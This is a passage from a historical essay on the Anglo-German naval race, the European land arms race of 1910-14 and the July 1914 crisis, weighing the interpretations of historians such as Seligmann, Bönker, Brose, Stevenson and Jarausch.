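Tirpitz wrote his programme into law, starting with the Navy Law of 1898, which provided for 19 battleships. The law of 1900 doubled that to 38. Both laws fixed the age at which the navy would replace each ship, so later parliaments could not easily cut the programme, and foreign governments could work out years ahead what Germany would build. After Britain launched *Dreadnought*, a 1906 amendment adapted the programme to the new types of ship, at a rate of three large ships a year. A 1908 amendment raised the rate to four a year for the next four years. The last amendment, in 1912, added three battleships and more sailors.

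Historians agree that Tirpitz built the fleet against Britain but disagree about why. Eckart Kehr argued in 1930 that the reasons were domestic. In his account, industrialists wanted the contracts, landowners wanted tariffs on imported grain, and each group supported the other's demand in order to hold off the socialists. Volker Berghahn developed the argument in 1971, proposing that Tirpitz designed the programme as a way out of a domestic crisis, because a great fleet would rally the middle classes to the monarchy and a permanent law would free the navy from parliament's control of the budget.

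Other historians see the pursuit of world power as the main motive. Bönker writes that the navy laws were meant to make Germany a viable world power, though he also describes the enthusiasm of the educated middle class and the industries that came to depend on the orders. Seligmann points out that Tirpitz and the Kaiser clearly stated their aim of challenging British sea power in secret documents, if not in public. These documents are good evidence because a politician who only wanted to win votes with a foreign threat would have less reason to keep up the pretence among his own officials. The choice of ships also counts against a purely domestic explanation. Cruisers for distant colonies would have brought industry contracts and pleased patriots just as well, whereas a mass of battleships in the North Sea made sense only against Britain.

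Kehr and Berghahn are more persuasive about why the programme lasted. Jobs, party loyalties and the navy's independence all depended on it, so there were reasons to keep building even when Britain was clearly not going to give way.

### The scare of 1909

The race was most intense in the winter of 1908–09, when the British government came to believe that Germany was secretly building ahead of its published schedule. Britain had ordered only two dreadnoughts in 1908. That October its naval attaché in Berlin, Captain Herbert Heath, reported that the German navy had placed contracts for two battleships from the next year's programme, about six months early and before the Reichstag had voted the money. The Admiralty had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers by the spring of 1912. It now thought 17 likely and 21 possible, while Britain would have only 18.

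Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* reconstructs what the Admiralty knew. Heath could not get into the Schichau shipyard at Danzig, so the Admiralty turned to Sir Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer and a director of the arms company Vickers. The yard refused him entry too, but he walked out onto the frozen water in front of it and saw that workers had already started on the keel of a large battleship. Captain Slade, the director of naval intelligence, thought German industry would soon be able to lay down eight or nine battleships a year, while the Admiralty had recently put the British maximum at six.

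The public demanded eight new dreadnoughts with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait." David Lloyd George, the chancellor of the exchequer, and Winston Churchill, then a junior cabinet member, opposed the cost. The admirals on the Admiralty's board threatened to resign if the government ignored their warnings. After months of argument, Britain ordered all eight.

By the spring of 1912 Germany had ten such ships. The intelligence was accurate, and Tirpitz admitted in March 1909 that he had promised two contracts early, which he said was to get a better price. But the Admiralty wrongly assumed that ships begun early would be finished early. British observers had seen Germany's impressive workshops but missed the delays in construction. German yards still needed 36 to 40 months for a large ship, partly because the navy kept changing designs and partly because the firms that made nearly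 all its armour plate delivered late.

The evidence suggests that the Admiralty believed its own warnings about Germany in 1909, although the historian Nicholas Lambert suspects that it played up public fear of Germany before the war to get more money. One of the admirals set out the same alarming figures in a private letter to a colleague whom he had no reason to deceive. Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, had got the post because the prime minister expected him to resist naval spending, yet he risked his career by demanding more. An internal Admiralty handbook still listed the early contracts as fact in 1913, when the Admiralty had nothing left to gain from the story.

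British leaders were sincere, but they greatly overestimated the danger. Gerald Spicer, a Foreign Office clerk, explained that what mattered about the Germans was "what they *can* do when the need arises", not what they said they were building. A government that arms against everything its rival could build will usually build too much, and its rival may then see the excess as a threat.

### Money, talks and the final count

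Britain responded with better ships as well as more of them. The first dreadnoughts had 12-inch guns, and by 1913 both countries were building ships with 15-inch guns. Every increase in size made the race more expensive, which hurt Germany more. Britain's Liberal government raised taxes in its "People's Budget" of 1909, which caused a constitutional crisis. The German central government relied on consumption taxes until 1913 and, according to Brose, had to borrow to pay for half of its new dreadnoughts. Germany also had to maintain a huge army. In 1913 it spent more than Britain on its forces altogether, £101.8 million to £77.1 million, but less than half as much on its navy.

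The two governments also tried to negotiate. From 1909 Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality before it would slow its warship building. Britain wanted the slowdown first and would not in any case leave Germany free to defeat France and Russia. The British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin in February 1912, while a new German navy bill was under discussion. He came back without an agreement, and the bill passed.

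Bönker thinks the talks never had a chance. Successive German chancellors and most of the civilian foreign policy elite wanted an agreement, but Tirpitz could block one. The British wanted to keep their superiority at a lower price, not to give any of it up. Tirpitz's strategy also made a compromise harder. If the fleet's purpose was to extract concessions, Germany could hardly limit it without getting a large one in return, and neutrality was the concession most dangerous for Britain to make.

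Bönker counts 45 British dreadnoughts and battle cruisers in service or under construction when the war began, against 26 German ones. Brose gives the same German total but only 37 British ships. Seligmann counts 32 dreadnought battleships ordered for the Royal Navy, excluding battle cruisers, which supports the higher British figure.

These totals are surprisingly close for a race that nearly everyone agrees Germany lost. Two-thirds of 45 is 30, so Germany was only four ships short of Tirpitz's ratio, and by Brose's count it had slightly exceeded it. The comparison overstates Germany's relative strength because it leaves out Britain's many older battleships. Even so, the plan seems to have failed more because the ratio did not have the effect Tirpitz expected than because Germany missed it. Britain had settled its quarrels with France and Russia and could concentrate its fleet in home waters.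 It was also planning a distant blockade. In May 1914 Tirpitz's chief aide, Eduard von Capelle, recognised that such a blockade would force the weaker German fleet to go out and attack.

### Whether Britain was racing against Germany

Until the 1970s most historians thought that the Royal Navy had modernised and regrouped because of Germany. Lambert and Jon Sumida have since argued that, at least until about 1906, the Admiralty worried more about its budget, France and Russia than about Germany. Andreas Rose builds on their work in *Between Empire and Continent*. In his account, the Boer War had left Britain short of money, and torpedoes, submarines and the telegraph were changing what a navy could do. The Admiralty hoped to use quality and mobility to stay ahead of every modern fleet, especially the French and American ones. It made Gibraltar, thirty hours' steaming from the North Sea, a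 major new station, which suited a fleet that might have to go in several directions.

Much of the argument concerns Sir John Fisher, the professional head of the navy from 1904 to 1910. When he commanded the Mediterranean Fleet from 1899 to 1902, Fisher warned repeatedly about the French and Russian navies, and above all about their fast armoured cruisers, which could attack British merchant ships. Lambert argues that he kept these concerns when he moved to the Admiralty. In this account, Fisher planned to defend the British Isles with destroyers and submarines, which Lambert calls "flotilla defence", and the empire's trade with battle cruisers, and did not want a fleet of battleships.

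Seligmann's reply, *The Franco-Russian Naval Threat in British Naval Thinking, 1899-1906*, draws on the Admiralty's files. It quotes British attachés who found that Russia's Black Sea Fleet was laid up for eight months of every year, and that French navy ministers changed often and tended to reverse their predecessors' orders. The director of naval intelligence concluded in 1900 that the Russian navy was "an artificial production". In 1904 Lord Charles Beresford, commander of the Channel Fleet, proposed out of chivalry to fight the Russian ships near him with only half of his own. His superiors reprimanded him for this but did not question whether half would be enough.

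On this view, Fisher's earlier warnings reflected his post, since any commander in the Mediterranean would ask for more ships there. Once he ran the whole navy, he dismissed similar pleas from Beresford. In January 1906 the Admiralty under Fisher proposed an alliance with France, which would have let Britain measure its navy only against Germany's.

Flotilla defence fits awkwardly with what Fisher did. He created a new Home Fleet, mainly of the newest battleships, and based it at the Nore in the Thames estuary. His war plans relied on those battleships to meet the German fleet. Lambert replies that the plans were a smokescreen, and revisionists also argue that officials later destroyed the papers that would have shown Fisher's real intentions. Seligmann, in *Naval History by Conspiracy Theory*, accepts that about 98 per cent of the Admiralty's registered files no longer exist. But the registers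 survive, so historians can usually check whether a supposedly destroyed paper was ever filed. Seligmann also objects that Lambert accepts documents that fit the theory and calls the others propaganda.

Seligmann is right about method, but his evidence about the early years proves a little less than he suggests. The Admiralty's low opinion of the French and Russian fleets left it free to think about Germany, but does not show how much it did so. Bönker takes a middle position, arguing that other threats and the need to save money shaped British building until well after 1906, and that Germany became the main concern by 1908. Seligmann and Morgan-Owen, in *Evolution or Revolution?*, recommend judging the navy by what it did rather than by what Fisher may have imagined. By that standard, Britain plainly built against Germany after 1908.

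The dispute over the earlier years still matters, because those were the years of the agreements with France and Russia. Rose follows the historians Keith Wilson and Keith Neilson, who argue that Britain made these agreements mainly to protect its empire, especially India, rather than to contain Germany. The dates give them some support, since Britain signed with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, before the German naval law of 1908 and the scare of 1909. The race at its height therefore cannot have created the Triple Entente, although the earlier German programme may have made old enemies look more attractive as partners. Brose thinks it did, and notes that the Admiralty was already moving battleships home in 1904, partly with Germany in mind. It is easier to show that the race made the Entente hard to leave. The debate continues in Martel (2026), *The Origins of the First World War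 Reconsidered*, which includes a chapter co-written by Rose on whether the Anglo-German antagonism was real and one by Seligmann on whether the arms race mattered.

### The case for and against the race as a cause

Niall Ferguson's *The Pity of War* (1998) contains the best-known argument that the naval race did not cause the war. In a passage that The Concord Review's *world war one* (2024) reproduces, Ferguson remarks that Grey was "always fond of explanations of the war which minimized human agency". He concludes that Britain won the naval race so decisively that it can hardly count as a cause.

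The timing supports his view. If naval tension had led directly to war, war would have been more likely in 1909 or 1912 than in 1914. Germany built ships more slowly from 1912, and its spending on new ships fell 15 per cent after 1911 as money went to the army. *The Naval Route to the Abyss* (2015), a collection of documents edited by Seligmann, Nägler and Epkenhans, titles its chapter on German naval policy between 1912 and 1914 "Decay". Bönker adds that diplomats had learned to set the naval question aside and deal with other business. Britain and Germany went to war in August 1914 over the German attack on France and Belgium.

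However, Ferguson's argument assumes that a race stops being dangerous once someone has won it, but the loser may still choose to fight. In October 1913 Tirpitz worried that Germany's fleet policy would prove to have been in vain, and according to his biographer Patrick Kelly, he thought Germany might have to "roll the dice in a war". Capelle was similarly gloomy the following May. France and Russia were now building dreadnoughts too, and by 1917 the Entente would have had 57 capital ships to the Triple Alliance's 44. The two admirals' remarks show that losing the naval race made some Germans more willing to risk war. They are weaker evidence about the decision to go to war, because neither man had much influence on it, and the generals who did were thinking mainly about Russia's army.

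There is better evidence that the race affected Britain's decision to enter the war. As the German fleet grew, the Admiralty brought battleships home from the Mediterranean. After 1911 British and French naval officials agreed that France would take main responsibility there while Britain protected the Channel. Neither government had formally promised to fight for the other. But on 3 August 1914 Grey told the House of Commons that France's northern coast lay undefended because the French fleet was in the Mediterranean. The cabinet had already promised to stop the German navy from attacking that coast. Without a large German fleet, Britain would have had little reason to make the arrangement with France.

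Germany then offered to leave the French coast alone if Britain stayed neutral, but Grey told the Commons that this offer was far too narrow. So the naval commitment drew Britain in but does not fully explain why it fought. Belgium also mattered, as did the fear of what Germany could do after winning. Brose argues that British leaders expected a victorious Germany to become too strong at sea for the Royal Navy to resist. That fear depended less on the 26 ships Germany had than on how many it might build once it no longer needed so large an army. A government that had lived through the naval scare of 1909 was likely to take that possibility seriously.

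The race also made the two peoples dislike each other. British readers bought novels about German invasions, and huge crowds in both countries watched ship launches and fleet reviews. The historian Jan Rüger calls these displays naval theatre, and they continued after Britain had won the race. Rose finds that naval experts and newspapers often had quite different views of the danger from the German fleet. Public hostility probably did more to limit what ministers could offer in negotiations than to make anyone want a war.

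### Two encyclopedia verdicts

Bönker and Brose, writing for the same encyclopedia, appear to disagree about the naval race partly because they are answering different questions. Bönker writes that it "did not cause the decision for war in 1914", while Brose writes that it played a direct part in turning a European war into a world war.

Bönker argues that the outcome of the naval race fed a panic among the German elite about losing their country's place as a world power, and that this panic was a necessary condition for Germany's brinkmanship in July 1914. If so, the race contributed to an underlying cause of the war, even though it was not a proximate cause. Bönker's argument shows that the race helped to produce the panic, but the panic had other sources, including the growth of Russia, and might have been just as strong without the race.

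Brose is more interested in why the war spread. He traces the German decision to fight mainly to fears about Russia on land, and uses the naval race chiefly to explain why Britain and the Ottoman Empire joined. The abstract of his entry, *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy* (2014), is less precise, because it lists German fears of Russia and British fears of the German navy together as contributing to the "outbreak and spread" of the war. Bönker says only that the German naval challenge coloured the British decision, while Brose treats fear of enemy sea power as the reason for it. The arrangement with France suggests that the naval challenge mattered more than "coloured" implies, but Brose's claim is too strong because Belgium and the wider balance of power were also important.

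His argument about the Ottoman Empire rests on the two dreadnoughts that the Admiralty seized to improve its chances in a North Sea battle, which it thought might decide the war in an afternoon. Of the three leading Ottoman ministers, Enver Pasha, Cemal Pasha and Talat Pasha, only Enver wanted to enter a general war in early August. But on 9 August Cemal demanded the ships back, the government warned its merchant captains that war with England was "not unlikely", and Talat organised anti-British demonstrations. In early October the Russian ambassador reported that the loss of the ships had turned the government and public opinion against the Entente.

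The seizure seems to have done more to settle which side the Ottomans would join than whether they would fight. They waited almost three months, until Enver brought them into the war by ordering the attack on Russia. The Anglo-German race explains why the Admiralty was so anxious to have two more battleships, but the Ottomans had bought them mainly because of their own naval rivalry with Greece. The *Goeben*, which led the attack, was more closely connected with the race, since it was one of the two ships whose early contracts had set off the scare of 1909.

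## The land arms race of 1910 to 1914

Germany built warships more slowly after 1911 because the money was going to its army, and other governments were making similar choices. The historian David Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, finds that military spending by the six European great powers rose by about 50 per cent between 1908 and 1913. The rise was steep by nineteenth-century standards, though less so than in the 1930s, and arms took a much smaller share of national income than at the height of the Cold War. British army spending was flat and Italy was fighting a war in Libya, so most of the increase came from the armies of Germany and Austria-Hungary on one side and France and Russia on the other. Stevenson thinks this competition contributed more directly to the outbreak of war than the naval race did.

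### From Russia's reorganisation to the Great Programme

For most of the decade before 1910 the continental armies hardly grew. Germany put its navy first, and its War Ministry feared that a bigger army would be less reliable against unrest at home. The French army was being criticized for its part in the Dreyfus affair, the wrongful conviction of a Jewish officer for treason, and in 1905 parliament cut infantry service from three years to two. The Austrian and Hungarian governments refused their general staff the money to expand. Russia had just lost a war to Japan, had four years of poor harvests and needed several divisions to control its own peasants. While Russia was this weak, generals in Berlin and Vienna could cite little threat from it when they asked for more men.

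Good harvests brought Russia more revenue after 1909, and in 1910 it reorganised its army. A new territorial system of mobilisation allowed the army to reach wartime strength faster. Stevenson considers the reorganisation the best candidate for the start of the race, although it was not especially threatening in itself. It also moved troops back from the tip of Russian Poland, and Russia's war plan that year was defensive. German and Austrian officers paid most attention to the faster mobilisation.

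The next steps followed from diplomatic crises. In the winter after its failure in Morocco in 1911, the German government decided to prioritize the army over the fleet, and it passed an army law in 1912. Serbia's expansion in the First Balkan War then ended Hungarian resistance to a bigger Austro-Hungarian army and prompted a second German law in 1913. The two German laws together added 166,000 troops, according to Echevarria (2015) in *Strategy and Arms Races*. France responded in 1913 by returning to three years of military service.

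Russia had meanwhile adopted a plan to invade Germany and Austria-Hungary at the same time. In December 1913 it agreed with France on a railway programme that would bring its troops to the front up to 30 per cent faster by 1917 or 1918. Its Great Programme of 1914 aimed to enlarge the peacetime army by 45 per cent, to 1,885,000 men, by 1917. It would also give Russia 8,358 quick-firing field guns, compared with the 6,004 Germany had in 1914. Brose, in 1914-1918-online, dates the programme to June. According to Stevenson, the Russian legislature gave its final approval on 7 July, the day after Bethmann Hollweg had given the Austrian ambassador the "blank cheque".

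Brose's figures show how suddenly the armies grew.

| Country | Peacetime army, 1911 | Peacetime army, 1914 | Army spending, 1911 (£ million) | Army spending, 1913 (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 613,000 | 811,000 | 46.9 | 78.3 |
| Austria-Hungary | 353,000 | 494,000 | 22.4 | 34.4 |
| France | 594,000 | 850,000 | 40.5 | 44.2 |
| Russia | 1,345,000 | 1,300,000 (1913) | 58.1 | 75.8 |

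The Russian army was no larger in 1913 than in 1911, although the figures seem to omit some 350,000 conscripts whom Russia kept in uniform beyond their normal term during the Balkan crisis. German planners mainly feared soldiers, guns and railways that Russia did not yet have. Between 1911 and 1913, German and Austro-Hungarian army spending rose by more than 60 per cent, compared with just over 20 per cent for France and Russia.

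Historians disagree about when the race began and who was reacting to whom. Stevenson starts it with Russia in 1910, while Brose writes that the rapid build-up of the Triple Alliance forced France and Russia to respond. David Herrmann, in *The Arming of Europe and the Making of the First World War* (1996), starts it in 1912. According to Powell's description of the book, Herrmann argues that an unprecedented race began when Russia seemed to be recovering its ability to fight, and that the atmosphere of competition made war far more likely in 1914 than ten years earlier. In *The Land Arms Race and World War I* (1998), Robert McTague finds that Herrmann concentrates on armies and inventions and gives politicians less attention, while an earlier book by Stevenson connects the arming to politics and diplomacy.

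### What governments wanted the soldiers for

By about 1910 the armies had mostly finished replacing their rifles and field guns, and from then on the powers competed mainly over how many trained men they could put into the field, and how quickly. Stevenson estimates that equipment took less than a quarter of continental army budgets. Brose calls technology the engine of the arms competition, which describes the earlier years fairly well, since German army spending rose by 28 per cent between 1904 and 1911 while the number of soldiers hardly changed.

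Long conscription was unpopular because it took sons from their families and workers from their employers. Arms manufacturers were too weak to force army laws through, and most of them cared more about warships. Governments therefore needed a foreign threat to persuade parliaments to pass the laws. Nationalist pressure helped, especially in Germany, where the Defence League, founded in 1912, soon had 360,000 affiliated members. But even the 1913 law gave the League less than it wanted.

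In their confidential papers, governments gave several reasons for arming. Austria-Hungary wanted to protect Bosnia from a Serbian attack, and France wanted stronger frontier garrisons against a surprise attack. Russia, humiliated in 1909, wanted to be able to stand firm in the next crisis. All of them also wanted a better chance of winning if war came, and this aim became more prominent in the papers as the crises went on. France's three-year law was partly meant to prepare the army for an immediate offensive into Germany.

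Echevarria explains the arms race mainly by deterrence and coercion. In his view, leaders saw arms build-ups as opportunities as well as dangers, and used them to intimidate or outmanoeuvre their rivals. The German laws of 1912 and 1913 were at least as much a reaction to a run of diplomatic defeats since 1905 as to Russia's recovery. Germany had failed to get its way by threats and wanted to threaten more effectively next time. He concludes that the arms race was "less a cause than an effect" of these strategies.

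The evidence about the 1912 law supports Echevarria. One argument for the law was that the navy had proved useless for applying pressure during the Moroccan crisis and that a stronger army might do better. But an arms build-up can be an effect of policy and still help cause a war. Several of Echevarria's examples had results that nobody wanted. Britain expanded its navy in 1889 to discourage competitors, for instance, and France and Russia increased their naval spending in response. His account also fits the German decisions of 1914 less well, because by then the generals were worried about losing a war in a few years' time, which is a different problem from lacking influence in a negotiation.

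### The balance in 1914 and the balance expected in 1917

In the spring of 1914 the German army was in a strong position that its leaders did not expect to keep. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told Bethmann Hollweg in March that the army had already carried out most of the 1913 law. France had called up two new age groups at once, so about two-thirds of its soldiers were fresh recruits. The French army also lacked a good modern rifle and had only 104 heavy 155-millimetre field guns. Germany had 400 similar guns, but they had to cover two fronts.

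By 1916 the French recruits would be trained, and by 1917 or 1918 Russia would have its new railways and its larger army. A Belgian law of 1913 would also strengthen the garrisons of Liège and Namur, fortresses that Germany's Schlieffen Plan depended on capturing quickly.

Germany could not easily pay to expand its army again. The government had financed the 1913 law with a one-off tax on wealth, which it got through the Reichstag only with Socialist votes. Moltke wanted the army to take every man fit to serve, but by May 1914 it was clear that the Reichstag would not fund a further increase. The left opposed more taxes on consumption, and the right was protesting against the taxes on wealth.

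Germany still had alternatives to war in June 1914. *Bayerische Dokumente zum Kriegsausbruch und zum Versailler Schuldspruch* (Dirr, 1925) prints a letter of 4 June from Count Lerchenfeld, the Bavarian envoy in Berlin, about a plan for new strategic railways that would let any army corps move quickly between the western and eastern borders. The estimated cost was 700 million marks, and Prussia had begun building without waiting for parliamentary approval. The railways were a slow and expensive way to keep up with Russia, and the investment suggests that the government had not already decided to go to war that summer.

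French and Russian leaders compared 1914 with the recent past, when their countries had been much weaker. In 1905 the French premier had dismissed his foreign minister rather than resist German demands, and in 1909 Russia had given way over Bosnia. By early 1912 the French general staff was becoming more confident that the two allies could win a European war, and it told the Russians so. In July 1914 the Russian war and navy ministers supported the foreign minister's policy of firmness. The same military changes that made Germany less willing to wait also made France and Russia less willing to back down.

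On purely military grounds, though, France and Russia had good reason to delay, since their position was due to improve. In *Better Now Than Later*, the political scientist Jack Snyder (2014) argues that all the continental great powers nevertheless saw 1914 as a favourable moment for war because of their domestic politics and their anxieties about allies. Poincaré, for example, may have feared that the new French parliament would weaken the three-year law that autumn. According to a review at H-Diplo/ISSF, Trachtenberg accepts that Germany fought a preventive war, meaning one started because the balance of power is expected to worsen, but he finds many parallels in Russian and French thinking. He argues that preventive motives cannot make Germany mainly responsible if its rivals had them too.

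### What Moltke and Bethmann Hollweg said

Moltke called for war repeatedly over about eighteen months. *The “War Council” (December 1912)*, a diary entry by Admiral Müller, who was present, records him saying at the council of 8 December 1912, "I consider a war inevitable—the sooner, the better." When Tirpitz asked for a delay, Moltke replied that the army's position would keep getting worse because Germany had limited money and its opponents could arm faster. Müller complained that Moltke had not drawn what Müller considered the obvious conclusion, that Germany should issue an ultimatum to provoke Russia or France into war.

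In the spring of 1914 Moltke told the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Germany should fight a preventive war while it still had a reasonable chance of winning. Jarausch (2012), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, cites Jagow's papers for this conversation. In early June Moltke said, "If only things would finally boil over", and added that the army was ready. In July, after the assassination, the Saxon military attaché reported him as saying that the situation would never again be so favourable, since neither France nor Russia had finished expanding its army.

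Bethmann Hollweg's position changed. In the conversation that Lerchenfeld described on 4 June 1914, the chancellor agreed that the right moment for a preventive war had passed and said Germany's chances had been greatest in 1905. He said the Kaiser had not fought such a war and would not fight one. Some conservatives hoped a war would strengthen the old order at home, but he expected a world war to strengthen the Social Democrats and perhaps topple several thrones.

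About five weeks later he issued the blank cheque. On 7 and 8 July he explained his decision to his assistant Kurt Riezler, saying that Germany's position would be untenable once Russia had finished its strategic railways in Poland. Riezler's diary quotes him as saying, "The future belongs to Russia which grows and grows." He also recognised that an attack on Serbia could lead to a world war. The foreign ministry had just received two general staff studies, one on the Russian railways and one on Russia's growing power, so the arms race affected his decision through specific, recent estimates.

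Bethmann Hollweg later admitted to the liberal politician Conrad Haussmann that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war". He said the generals had told him that Germany could still fight without being defeated, "but not in two years". Haussmann's note is dated 24 February 1918, almost nine months before the fighting ended, although Brose places the remark after the war.

Lerchenfeld's letter is the best evidence of what the chancellor thought before the crisis. He wrote it the day after their conversation, more than three weeks before the assassination, when neither man had a war to justify. It shows that the chancellor was worried about Russia but did not want to start a war over it. Riezler's diary is less reliable because some of the surviving entries from July and August 1914 are later rewritings, according to 1914-1918-online's *Riezler, Kurt*. Haussmann recorded what the chancellor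 remembered after losing office, when he was tormented by the war and attributed the military argument to the generals.

### A planned war or an accepted risk

Fischer's followers read such statements as signs of a plan. They have a strong case about what the army wanted. Lambi, in *Epilogue*, concludes that the army saw July 1914 as the opportunity for the preventive war it had advocated since 1912. But Moltke had given the same advice before, and Germany had stayed at peace. He did not make the final decision, and civilian leaders had resisted him. Rauchensteiner (2014), in *The First World War*, notes that in June 1914 Bethmann Hollweg was still refusing to provoke a war and the Austrian foreign minister, Berchtold, was equally opposed. In Rauchensteiner's view, soldiers and some politicians in other countries had similar ideas about striking early.

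Jarausch proposes that Bethmann Hollweg took a calculated risk. The chancellor hoped for a quick local war in which Austria-Hungary would defeat Serbia and the Entente would break up. He was prepared for a continental war against France and Russia, which the general staff thought Germany had a good chance of winning. Only a world war, with Britain on the other side, seemed too dangerous to him. In this account, the military balance made the gamble look acceptable in 1914 and much less so in 1917, though Germany had not armed in order to fight in 1914.

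Moran (2002), in *Preventive War and the Crisis of July, 1914*, agrees that Germany did not plan the First World War, but judges its leaders more severely. In Moran's account, they wanted a confrontation in the Balkans that would break the Franco-Russian alliance, and were willing to risk a continental war that only Russian concessions could prevent, though nobody in Berlin seriously expected Russia to make them. They feared that Russian modernisation would make the Schlieffen Plan unworkable and force Germany into a more defensive posture. Moran argues that Germany was not trying to avoid an attack, since no other power was seeking war with it.

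The evidence suggests that Germany accepted the risk of a general war rather than following a long-standing plan to start one. Stevenson finds no conclusive proof that Germany enlarged its army in order to start a general war, although its leaders had considered the option since at least 1912. Bethmann Hollweg's change of position is also hard to explain by armaments alone, because Russia's programme was already known when he spoke against preventive war in early June. The main new event between then and 6 July was the assassination, which gave Austria-Hungary a reason to fight and left Germany afraid of losing its only important ally if it held back. But accepting the risk was not much more innocent than planning a war, because Bethmann Hollweg knew that a general war could follow.

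### Two races that ended in war and one that did not

Stevenson compares the race of 1910–14 with two earlier ones. Prussia had begun to enlarge its army in 1860, and in 1866 it defeated Austria in a few weeks. The French authorities then estimated that Prussia had 1.2 million trained men and France had 288,000. Napoleon III wanted to make all able-bodied men liable for service, but his parliament and generals resisted, and the law of 1868 mostly strengthened second-line troops. France did produce a million chassepot rifles, which were better than the Prussian ones, but Prussia bought from Krupp new steel artillery that France failed to match.

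In July 1870 the French and Prussian armies both told their governments that they were ready for war. Helmuth von Moltke the elder, uncle of the German chief of staff in 1914, thought it better to fight then than to wait for France to gain men and modern weapons. The French war minister boasted that his army was ready "to the last gaiter button", and feared that parliament would soon cut its budget. The Prussian leader Otto von Bismarck edited a telegram so that the French would take it as an insult, and France declared war. France lost badly because its rearmament had not reduced Germany's advantage by much, whereas by 1914 that advantage had shrunk.

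The race of 1887–93 began in much the same way. A French war minister, General Georges Boulanger, made speeches hinting at revenge, and Russia and Austria-Hungary quarrelled over Bulgaria. Germany passed four army laws, and France and Austria-Hungary one each. Germany's peacetime army grew from 427,000 men in the mid-1880s to 557,000 after 1893, and its army budget doubled in seven years. Between 1883 and 1893 Russia increased its garrison in Poland from 227,000 men to 610,000. German generals again feared that their rivals would overtake them, and in 1887 the elder Moltke advocated preventive war against Russia, as he had against France in 1875.

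Bismarck overruled him both times with the emperor's support, even in the winter of 1887–88, when he was almost alone in doing so. He argued that rearmament could keep the peace. He had provoked the war of 1870, when he wanted to bring the south German states under Prussian leadership. By 1887 he had long since done that, so his refusal was not simply a matter of temperament.

The generals also lacked a workable plan of attack. New French fortresses seemed to rule out another quick invasion, and the general staff increasingly doubted that it could defeat Russia quickly. By 1890 Moltke publicly doubted that a short victory over a great power was still possible. Only after 1905 did the army's deployment schedules include going around the French fortresses through Belgium. Without a promising offensive, Germany had more reason to use its new soldiers as a deterrent.

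The crises then eased. Boulanger's movement collapsed in 1889, French military spending grew more slowly, and Russia turned much of its attention to Asia. In 1897 Russia and Austria-Hungary agreed to leave the Balkans as they were. France and Russia still had a military alliance against Germany, but both were also competing with Britain at sea and overseas. The race ended with larger armies on all sides and a fairly stable balance, which lasted until Japan defeated Russia. This race fits Echevarria's view of arms as instruments, since the German War Ministry wanted the 1893 law to be so large that France could not keep up, and Chancellor Leo von Caprivi presented it as a way of deterring Russia.

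### What three cases can show

Stevenson concludes that an arms race is most dangerous near the crossover point, when one side is about to overtake the other. He suggests looking for the same danger in the late 1930s, when Britain and France were catching up with Germany, and in the early 1960s, when the United States pulled ahead of the Soviet Union. The United States and the Soviet Union did not go to war, however, and the fears of the late 1880s also passed without one. In 1870 the crossover was largely imaginary. Leaders act on what they expect, so a mistaken forecast can be as dangerous as a correct one. But if expected crossovers count, a historian can find one in almost any race in which one side is worried.

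If the build-up of 1887–93 counts as an arms race, it proves that arms races do not always lead to war. Stevenson's comparison is a much weaker guide to how often they do. He chose three periods of intense arming, so he cannot show whether war was less common in quieter periods. The cases are also not independent, since Germany or Prussia was at the centre of all three, and France built the fortresses that helped keep the peace in the 1880s because of its defeat in 1870. Finally, by 1914 Germany had a different chancellor and a plan of attack, and there had been a series of crises in the Balkans. Three cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

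The chiefs of the German general staff recommended war sooner rather than later in 1870, 1875, 1887, 1912 and 1914. Their advice alone cannot explain why war came only in 1870 and 1914, since political leaders also had to agree. Stevenson therefore insists that the Germans were not compelled to react as they did after Sarajevo, any more than the French were after Bismarck's telegram in 1870.

He nevertheless calls the race and the associated shift in the military balance a "necessary precondition" of the war in 1914, and critical to its timing. The claim about timing is well supported if "timing" means a dangerous period of two or three years. Before 1912 Russia was too weak to resist, and after about 1917 Germany would have found a two-front war much harder to consider. The balance does not explain why war came in August rather than the previous spring.

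The three cases cannot show that the arms race was necessary for the wider war of 1914, because that depends on what would have happened without the race. The best evidence comes from 1909, when an unprepared Russia abandoned Serbia and there was no war. Had Russia been as weak in 1914, it might well have done the same, in which case Austria-Hungary's war would have stayed in the Balkans. It is harder to establish that the race was necessary on the German side, since Bethmann Hollweg also feared losing Austria-Hungary, and that fear might have been enough on its own.

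Stevenson's wording also joins two things that could have happened separately. Russia was recovering from defeat, with better harvests and growing revenue, and would probably have become stronger whatever Germany did. The race worsened Germany's position in the west, because Germany's 1913 law prompted France to keep its soldiers for a third year. Without that law, Moltke would have had fewer men in 1914, but he might also have faced a smaller French army in 1916.

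## The July crisis and whether another trigger would have done

Moltke had been calling for war since 1912, and Germany's leaders already knew about Russia's army programme, yet Europe was still at peace when the archduke died. General war came five weeks later, after a series of decisions by ministers in several capitals. At almost every step they had an alternative, often one proposed by a colleague or an ally. The more armaments and war plans had closed off these alternatives, the more of the war one can attribute to the arms race.

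### Vienna and Berlin decide on a war with Serbia

The day after the assassination, Conrad demanded that Austria-Hungary mobilise against Serbia. Berchtold preferred to start with demands, such as requiring Serbia to dissolve certain organisations and dismiss its chief of police. A limited settlement was still possible, but Germany helped to rule it out. Its ambassador in Vienna, Heinrich von Tschirschky, at first advised the Austrians against hasty steps. Mombauer's *July Crisis 1914*, in 1914-1918-online, recounts that the Kaiser wrote angrily on Tschirschky's report, "Who authorized him to act that way?", and that Tschirschky then stopped urging caution. On 5 July the Austrian envoy Alexander von Hoyos came to Berlin, and the Kaiser and Bethmann Hollweg promised Austria-Hungary unconditional support, known as the blank cheque.

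Germany could have attached conditions to its promise of support, such as approval of the demands to Serbia. Mulligan (2015), in *Germany's Blank Cheque to Austria-Hungary*, notes that some historians read the promise as an attempt to turn a regional crisis into a European war, and others as an attempt to keep the war in the Balkans. On Jarausch's account, Bethmann Hollweg hoped to keep the war in the Balkans but accepted the risk of a European one. The forecast of the military balance in 1917 influenced him, but no war plan forced him to act, since no country had yet mobilised. A Balkan quarrel also suited Germany because Austria-Hungary was certain to take part, whereas it might have stayed out of a war over Morocco.

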